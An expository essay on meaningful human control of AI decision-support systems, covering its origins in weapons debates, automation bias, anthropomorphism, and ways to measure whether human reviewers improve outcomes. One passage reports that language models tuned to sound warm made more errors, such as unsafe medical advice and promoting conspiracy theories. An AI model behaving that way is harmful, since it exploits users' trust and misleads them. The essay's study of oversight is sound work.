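# Designing for Meaningful Human Control over AI Decision Support and Conversational Systems

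## Meaningful human control, automation bias and anthropomorphism

Meaningful human control is the principle that when a machine takes part in a consequential decision, the outcome should depend on a person's informed judgement, and someone should fairly be held responsible for it. The idea began in debates about autonomous weapons and has spread to medicine, hiring, lending, driving and software. It matters a great deal for decision support systems, which recommend, rank, score or warn while a person formally decides. When a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has already marked suspicious regions, or a recruiter opens a list of candidates that a program has already sorted, the employer can truthfully report that a human made the decision.

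The radiologist and the recruiter each act at a decision point, a moment in a workflow when a person's judgement can stop, change or release what the system does, but they may still make no difference to the outcome. If the radiologist would have signed any report the program produced, her judgement changed nothing, however senior she is and however carefully the hospital recorded her signature. Automation bias and anthropomorphism make this more likely. Automation bias is the habit of following an automated output, or relying on the absence of one, instead of checking other evidence. Anthropomorphism is the habit of treating a machine as if it had feelings, intentions or understanding.

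### Where the phrase came from

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area, finds a target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" further, and would be legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. Meanwhile, ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, contrasted these two positions and called for "meaningful human control" instead.

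Article 36 complained that the ministers' promise ruled out almost nothing, because somebody sets the mission parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon, so there is always human control in some loose sense. It wanted each individual attack to meet three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. Second, the operator has to take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result. The requirements applied to individual attacks because, when one authorisation covers many attacks, nobody considers the target and context of each.

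UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI* that by 2014 the term was a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It still has no universally accepted definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

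### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), made the most influential attempt to define meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by explaining why being "in the loop" is not enough. A person can influence one part of a process while the morally important part lies elsewhere. A person can also lack the information or options to do anything useful, for instance if the whole job is "pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a description they take from Horowitz and Scharre. Even someone with real influence may not know what the machine can do.

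Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will to work out what meaningful human control requires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees good reason to go outside and help a stranger, but cannot, has a mechanism that does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed man has a mechanism that responds to somebody else's reasons. Counting the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

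The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test for whether it responds comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method tracks whether children are present at a target, for example, when it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were not. A record of correct answers is not enough to pass this test. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies without a mistake because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also has to extend from facts to reasons, so the system should behave differently if the relevant people had different moral reasons for acting.

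The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects.

A bank's software scores each loan application for the likelihood of repayment and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer clicks to confirm. The reasons that should govern the bank's decision include the applicant's ability to repay, the legal ban on discrimination and the need to treat similar cases alike. Suppose one applicant's income fell last year because of parental leave but has since recovered, and the new payslips are in the file. If the officer reads them and approves the loan despite a low score, she and the software together have tracked the reason that matters here, the applicant's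 ability to repay. If she confirms the refusal because she confirms every recommendation, they have not. This is true even if the score is right about most applicants, since it may rely on their postcodes, much as the classifier relied on snow.

Tracing can fail in the same bank without anyone being careless. The analysts who built the score know it works badly for people with irregular incomes, but they assume the officers catch those cases. The officers know they answer for refusals, but they think the score already takes income history into account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders. Nobody both understands the system's limits and feels responsible for its outcomes, which creates a responsibility gap.

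Their definition allows a system to be under meaningful human control while following the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its operator. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack still controls it, which is why she is culpable. The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant, and which ones. This makes a system difficult to audit, because two auditors could agree on every fact about the bank and still disagree about whether its lending tracks the right reasons.

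### What designers and overseers need

An engineer cannot carry out the instruction "make the system track moral reasons." *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), which van den Hoven co-wrote, tries to make this requirement more practical by proposing four properties that a team can work on during development. One of its two running examples is a company whose software scores recorded video interviews and passes every candidate above a threshold to the next round.

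1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain. Makers of automated cars already list the roads and conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the question of where a system ought to operate, and by whose values. For the hiring software this might include reducing discrimination and respecting candidates' say over how they present themselves. The answer may also be that the software should not operate there at all.
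2. People and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. "Teamwork" and "creativity" mean different things in different jobs, so applicants, employer and software need to be working with the same meaning.
3. People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Here there is an ordering: responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability.
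4. Explicit links connect what the software does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility, through records that others can inspect.

The ordering in the third property is useful for judging an approval step. A manager who has the final say on hiring has authority. But if the manager signs off on the software's recommendations without assessing anyone, they lack the ability to use that authority, and holding them responsible is unfair. The same is true if the software delivers its assessments only after the selection is over. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the four properties through structured brainstorming across disciplines and did not test them on a working system, so the list can help identify where control can fail, but not how often it does.

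In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start instead with the human overseer. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means that the person can actually change the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken, or if everyone in the office ignores their objections by default; Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and which action would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, the oversight is ineffective and the fault lies in the job. Fitting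 intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An overseer of university admissions who overrides high rankings of applicants of colour out of racism meets the other three conditions, but their oversight is still ineffective.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

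For the loan officer, this turns a vague worry into specific things to check: whether her overrides (decisions that depart from the software's output) stand or a supervisor routinely reverses them, whether she can see the payslips or only the score, how many files she handles in an hour, and whether her bonus depends on volume. Some well-meant measures can both help and hinder oversight. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability may make overseers more attentive, but that an officer who has to write a report after every override may stop overriding in cases where she would find it hard to explain herself. If a bank requires a written reason only for disagreement, it makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it.

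### Kinds of decision point

The debate over autonomous weapons split early on whether a person must decide every case. Peter Asaro and others held that control requires an operator who decides to start each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures before deploying a weapon are already in control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed partly with each side. They argued that control does not require closeness in time or space, but that a written procedure does not give commanders the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

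The bank faces the same choice. It can require an officer to approve each loan. It can let the software pay out automatically while an officer watches the queue and stops payments that look wrong. It can set rules in advance, such as letting the software lend up to a certain sum but requiring it to refer anyone with an irregular income. Or it can review totals monthly, comparing approval rates between groups and adjusting the threshold.

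*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) divides these arrangements into two kinds. Human involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate in the first case and a switch in the second. The two can be told apart by whether lending stops when the officer is away, as it does with a gate, or continues. Baum and Laux think that moving from approval to veto changes the person's role in kind, whereas an influential scale of automation treats the move as a slight increase in automation, with "executes that suggestion if the human approves" at level 5 and "allows the human a restricted time to veto" at level 6.

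Under this scheme, approving each loan is constitutive, while live monitoring, periodic review and advance rules are corrective. Of these three, only live monitoring can change the current decision. Periodic review changes later decisions, and advance rules change the range of decisions the software can make.

Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where a person must approve each decision, is often not the stronger safeguard. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is causally necessary to every decision but oversees none of them, and a well-prepared monitor who can step in when needed may protect people better. Meaningful control requires the outcome to depend on the person's judgement, not just their click, and a workflow diagram cannot establish whether it does. They also hold that oversight is corrective by definition, so an officer who must both make the decisions and oversee the software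 has conflicting roles. Where a bank cannot separate these roles, they suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation, or showing the officer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

Combining several kinds of decision point makes sense because each catches problems that the others miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, a developer notices accuracy drifting over many scans and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining to meet regulations. If a bank approves fewer women than equally qualified men, its monthly totals can reveal the disparity when no single loan file would, but too late for the applicants already refused. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed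 oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Rules set in advance matter most for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, files or accounts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every action, she is back to handling each item herself. If she only reviews patterns afterwards, the review is too coarse to protect commitments such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They therefore propose that she write a "normative agenda" beforehand, made up of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises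 the agenda.

This builds on a refinement of tracking that distinguishes proximal from distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as the intention to send this draft, while distal reasons are the broader plans and values behind it. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield flawlessly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to include the distal reasons, which a human assistant would learn through training and conversation. Their proposal is philosophical and has not been tested in a trial. It depends largely on people revising the agenda, since an agenda that nobody revisits is only a set of fixed settings.

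### Automation bias

Each of these decision points relies on a person looking at the evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in simulated flights with highly computerised cockpits, and described automation bias as using a machine's cues as a mental shortcut instead of actively looking for information and thinking it through. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a loan officer refuses a sound applicant because of a bad score. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a loan officer accepts a forged payslip because the fraud check raised no alarm.

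*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press buttons when certain events occurred, 100 in all. One group worked unaided. The other had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

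Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it every time, and only one never did.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so excessive faith in the machine does not explain their behavior. They estimated that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, and they had perfect instruments in front of them. This casts doubt on the simplest remedy, a notice that the AI can make mistakes. Students who had the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it (88.67 against 83.68). A decision aid can therefore raise average performance while its users become poor at catching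 its mistakes. The students were earning course credit, with no lives at stake, so the exact rates should not be assumed to hold for pilots or doctors.

Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks, so automation bias is not simply laziness either. Better systems make this more tempting. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit becomes what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

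In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation changes the human's job rather than removing the human. As Baum and Laux summarise the argument, the remaining work is often more demanding, and it falls to someone who now has less practice and is less involved. An operator who used to run the process now has to monitor it and take over when it goes wrong. People are worse at monitoring than at the work that was automated, because their attention drifts over long uneventful stretches and anomalies that recur without consequence start to look normal. Taking over also requires skills that the operator no longer exercises.

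More recent evidence fits this picture, though it is incomplete. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced, the kind of skill loss Bainbridge predicted. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The finding about effort is more useful to designers, who can do little about users' attitudes but can decide how many clicks a correction takes.

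Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated, and that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Long-term studies are scarce, and researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice. Bengio and colleagues discuss countermeasures including drills that test whether staff rely on AI too much, and "cognitive forcing" designs that make users think slowly before they accept a suggestion. Both conflict with the convenience that leads many people to delegate work to AI, since a design that makes them do the work again removes part of what they wanted.

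The aim is for people to accept good AI advice and reject bad advice, not simply to disagree more. Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, while underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Sterz and colleagues report that people also underrely on AI, when they trust the system too little or themselves too much. They also point to cases in which operators did catch automated systems' errors. An officer who overrides the score at random has a lot of influence over who gets a loan but provides no useful oversight, so measures of oversight have to separate the willingness to override from the ability to tell good outputs from bad.

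### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or understanding to a machine. It can add to unearned trust because people take warmth and apparent concern as signs that someone understands them and means well, and a chatbot can produce the same signs without any such understanding. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A user who checks a friendly system less carefully may therefore be doing so when it is more likely to be wrong.

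## How to measure whether a human reviewer changes the outcome

To find out whether its loan officers improve on its software, a bank needs to measure how often the software is right alone, how often officers are right alone, and how often officers are right when they use the software, all on the same kind of cases. The officers' accuracy alone, called the unassisted baseline, won't be in the bank's ordinary records, because nobody decides without the software once it is running. To measure this baseline, the bank can hide the software's score from some officers or have every officer record a judgement before seeing the score.

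The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, also judges oversight by results, calling it effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Measuring that impact requires a baseline. According to Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone.

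The two criteria can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reviewers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. A company that compared only those two figures would see a gain of 14 points and miss that the AI alone was four points more accurate than people using it. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

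The reverse of the hotel case also occurs. In Schlicker and colleagues' trial with heart sounds, doctors working with a failing AI did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. So the bank should report how the officer's decisions with the software compare with the software's alone and with her own unaided decisions. Her review is justified if the joint decisions are better than the software's, and using the software is justified if they are at least as good as her unaided ones. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for results better than both, and treat it as a more demanding standard than catching errors or taking over when the AI fails.

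A bank should also keep using the baseline it measured before the software was introduced. Officers may lose practice once they have the software, as happened to the doctors whose unaided tumour detection fell within three months. If the bank remeasured the baseline each year, it could pass the test because its officers had got worse unassisted, which would make the baseline easier to match.

### Results across many experiments

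Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine studies that used different scales, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

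The average combined two opposite results. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine, which would explain why the results for birds and hotel reviews differed. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these results are directly relevant to human review.

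Most of the AI in the earlier set was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

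The shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The human audits of the agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers for each step. The two syntheses differ on explanations. The 2024 synthesis found no detectable difference when the AI explained its advice, while in the 2026 synthesis explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better in the newer data, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons between studies do not establish causes. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so a bank has to test its own officers rather than rely on the average.

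### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Suppose the bank runs the test and finds that its officers lower accuracy slightly. They might be unable to recognise the software's mistakes, or they might recognise them fairly well but override too freely. These faults need different remedies, and accuracy alone doesn't show which one is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating them with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model how people pick out signals from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives.

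In the standard model, every output makes the officer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the amount varies and the two groups overlap. The model represents the groups as bell curves of equal width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. She overrides an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. The criterion, written c, is how far that threshold lies above the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means she is reluctant to override.

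Nobody can observe her suspicion, but her overrides are enough to estimate both numbers. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that she overrides and F the share of right outputs that she overrides. The formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply to decision support, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.05) is −1.64, because 5% of the curve lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the centre.

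Take 1,000 yes/no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The officer overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. So H is 0.40 and F is 0.05, which gives:

d′ = −0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.39

c = −½ (−0.25 − 1.64) ≈ 0.95

She has some ability to spot mistakes and is cautious about overriding the software. The software alone was right 900 times. She reversed 45 of those correct recommendations and fixed 40 wrong ones, so after her review the bank is right 900 − 45 + 40 = 895 times. Overriding 8.5% of the recommendations looks like active control, but it lowered accuracy from 90% to 89.5%.

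A cautious reviewer with real ability can still lower accuracy when right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, because mistakenly overriding 5% of the right outputs does more damage than catching 40% of the wrong ones repairs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for the best override threshold, whose first term is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the officer should override only when what she sees in the file is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With her present sensitivity, she would then override about 29 outputs instead of 85, roughly 19 of them wrong and 10 right. Accuracy would rise by about 1.4 percentage points to 90.9%, less than one point above the software alone. Any further gain would require her to get better at recognising errors.

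The rule also depends on the stakes. If letting a wrong output through does nine times the harm of overturning a right one, that offsets the nine-to-one ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. The officer should then override whenever the evidence in the file alone makes an error look likelier than not, ignoring how rare errors are. She would catch about 76 of the 100 wrong outputs and overturn about 219 right ones. Accuracy would drop to roughly 76%, but this would still be her best policy because it does the least total harm. Even her original record of 40 catches and 45 mistaken overrides reduces total harm if a missed error is more than one-eighth worse than a needless override. The bank therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before anyone can say whether she is helping.

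Response bias can also shift without any visible change in accuracy. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a theme was present among 16 words, some of them misleading. Some participants had no AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, or tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before declaring that a theme was there, and this was as true of participants who knew more about the task as of those who knew less. In forensic work, which inspired the puzzle, the same shift would mean more false accusations, and a laboratory that tracked only accuracy would not notice. (Benk and Miller's criterion concerns the puzzle itself, not the AI's mistakes, so a lower value does not mean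 that people overrode the AI more.)

### Planting known errors

To calculate H, the bank needs to know which outputs were wrong, but in daily work it often finds out late or never. One solution is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real or test cases and measure how often reviewers catch them.

Measuring an officer's catch rate precisely requires many seeded errors. If she catches 12 of 20, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to show whether she catches more than half. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. If the bank seeds one file in fifty and she handles 40 files a day, 20 errors take five weeks and 100 take half a year.

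The formulas also fail on small samples. An officer who catches all ten errors has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual correction, which adds one half to the number caught and one to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The same correction applies to F.

Airports already do this on a large scale through threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a prohibited item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require the system by law. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose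 catch rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before resuming work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how reliably the scores measure differences between screeners. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport had seen over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which required 159 to 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year.

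They also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real items. For each standard deviation increase in the planted-image score, a screener's odds of passing a covert test were about one and a half times as high. In earlier research, one analysis found a moderate correlation and another found none.

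The airport experience also shows problems with this method. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, the screeners judged about a third to be unrealistic, for instance because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse where no one would hide it. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted images instead of real threats. In Buser and colleagues' data, the catch rate was higher for planted images than in covert tests, so finding 90% of planted images does not mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Similarly, a bank that plants only crude errors, such as a salary with an extra zero, will not learn how well its officers catch subtler ones.

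Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to report one, and airports plant threat images partly to counteract this. The catch rate measured this way applies to screeners who expect to see a threat several times a shift. If the bank stops planting errors, it can't assume its officers will keep catching real ones at the same rate.

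Most airports' scores also leave out false alarms, a gap that matters more for AI review. Buser and colleagues could measure only the catch rate, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for oversized liquids or laptops left inside. On that measure, a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. The bank should therefore also mix in files where it knows the software was right and count how often officers override those. It must withdraw all the seeded files before anyone acts on them, since a planted refusal would otherwise reach a real applicant.

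### Choices without a right answer

Some decisions can't be scored in this way. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. In other cases there is no single right answer, since two good candidates for a job may differ in ways that reasonable employers weigh differently. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection to unfair outputs, but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness to define what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), ask whose standard it should be, for example whether an employer's reviewer is bound by a minimum selection rate for minority groups set by the supplier of the hiring software. They conclude that it is hard to establish that automation bias has distorted a decision when the unbiased outcome is uncertain, and that for now expert testimony may be the only workable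 proof.

An experiment can still measure the AI's influence. The flip rate is how much more often people choose an option when the AI favours it than when the AI favours the alternative:

flip rate = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

Suppose 200 recruiters compare the same two candidates, Ana and Ben, and a coin toss decides which one the AI recommends to each recruiter. If 70 of the 100 recruiters who see Ana recommended choose her, and 45 of the 100 who see Ben recommended choose her, the flip rate is the difference, 25 percentage points. If nobody picks a candidate just to defy the AI, about a quarter of recruiters would have chosen whichever person it recommended. A flip rate of zero means the recommendation has no net effect, and a rate of 100 means the recruiters don't change the outcome.

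The coin toss is essential because, in ordinary use, the AI may recommend Ana for being stronger and the recruiters may choose her for the same reason. Their agreement wouldn't show that the AI influenced them. Random assignment removes that other explanation, and researchers have used it with data analysts by giving their AI agent an opinion at random. In live hiring, a coin toss would affect somebody's job, so an employer would run the test on past or invented applications.

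A third group that sees no recommendation makes the result easier to interpret. If 60 of 100 unaided recruiters choose Ana, then the AI's support raised her share by 10 points and its opposition lowered it by 15. The flip rate describes the group, though. It can't establish whether the AI changed a particular decision, because no recruiter can judge the same pair twice without remembering the first time. It also can't establish whether the influence was bad, because it is sensible for a recruiter to give weight to a generally reliable adviser, even if the advice in this experiment was chosen at random.

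### Evidence that is easier to collect

Organisations have simpler measures, of which the override rate is the most tempting. The officer in the worked example overrode 8.5% of recommendations, but two other officers with the same rate would have had very different effects on the 1,000 files.

| Officer | Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | Right outputs overridden (of 900) | d′ | Accuracy after review |
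|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides at random | 8.5 on average | 76.5 on average | 0 | 83.2% |
| Worked example | 40 | 45 | 1.39 | 89.5% |
| Overrides only errors | 85 | 0 | about 4.3, with the correction | 98.5% |

A target for overrides would do harm, because reviewers could meet it most easily by overriding at random. An override rate of zero over thousands of files is informative, at least when the software is known to make mistakes, because a reviewer who never overrides it can't be correcting any of them.

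Time on task has a similar limitation. An officer who approves a file in two seconds has not read the payslips, but a longer review is not necessarily a better one. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence themselves took 48.5 seconds per puzzle and people who simply received a recommendation took 28.9, with no significant difference in accuracy. People can spend the extra time looking for reasons to agree.

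Trust ratings and people's own accounts are reliable only if reviewers notice how the AI affects them, and often they don't. A user who says "I always check" may sincerely believe it and be wrong. As the AI in Schlicker and colleagues' trial went from 90% right to always wrong, doctors' average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, and just 12.5% of them mentioned a decline unprompted. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy but followed it anyway, so their accounts would have led an interviewer to underestimate how much they relied on it.

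All of this makes compliance hard to audit with a form. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained, has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. The bank could tick every item while its officers approve everything. Experiments measure whether overseers catch errors, but they need people who know how to run them, they may need repeating whenever the software or staff change, and their results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. That seems reasonable for low stakes. For lending or medicine, a fully ticked checklist is weak grounds for skipping the experiment, because it would not reveal the failures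 described here.

### Whether the reviewer should stay

Suppose the bank's software improves until it is right 99% of the time, and the officer still overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. In every 1,000 files, she now corrects 4 errors and introduces about 50, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 94.5%. Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have concluded that human review should be removed in such cases.

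Their argument begins with the carelessness people learn from using reliable automation, which neither expertise nor training cures. A second difficulty, which Bainbridge pointed out, is that when an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the human monitor has no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject. The dangerous systems are therefore those that work well enough to make reviewers careless but still make mistakes that matter. People stay alert when a tool is plainly poor, and a tool far better than any person makes so few mistakes that inattention hardly matters. So for high-stakes decisions, an organisation should generally wait until the software clearly outperforms a proficient human, and then let it decide without human intervention. Where it can, the organisation should divide the decision into parts, give the software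 only the parts it does better, and keep people fully occupied with the rest.

New Zealand's state accident insurer planned a process of this kind in 2018. It receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Software built on 12 million past claims would accept simple claims by itself and pass the rest to staff. The software could not decline a claim, so a person would still handle every case that might be refused, and nobody would have to monitor the acceptances.

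The meta-analyses partly support the argument, since adding a person to a stronger AI reduced performance on average. Its weak point is the phrase "clearly better", because software that is right about 99% of applicants can still be wrong about most of those with irregular incomes, if there are few of them. An officer who would do harm by reviewing everyone might still be worth keeping to review only that group.

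Defenders of human review also reply that ordinary accuracy is only part of a reviewer's job. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, draws on work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who identified eight roles that a human in the loop may be expected to play. These include improving accuracy and limiting the harm when something goes wrong.

That second role would be useful when the software malfunctions. Suppose a faulty data feed cuts the original software's accuracy from 90% to 50% for a week. If the officer keeps her usual rates, she catches 200 of 500 errors, spoils 25 of 500 right answers, and raises accuracy to 67.5%. She lowers accuracy by half a point in a normal week and raises it by 17.5 points in a bad one, so she improves average accuracy if more than about one week in 36 is bad. But this assumes that she goes on catching errors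 when the software fails, and the doctors' performance in the heart-sound trial gives little reason to expect that. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track an AI's results across many patients, may be better placed to notice a breakdown than a doctor treating one patient under time pressure. The risk of malfunction is therefore a good reason to have people monitor the system, but a weaker reason to have a person approve every case.

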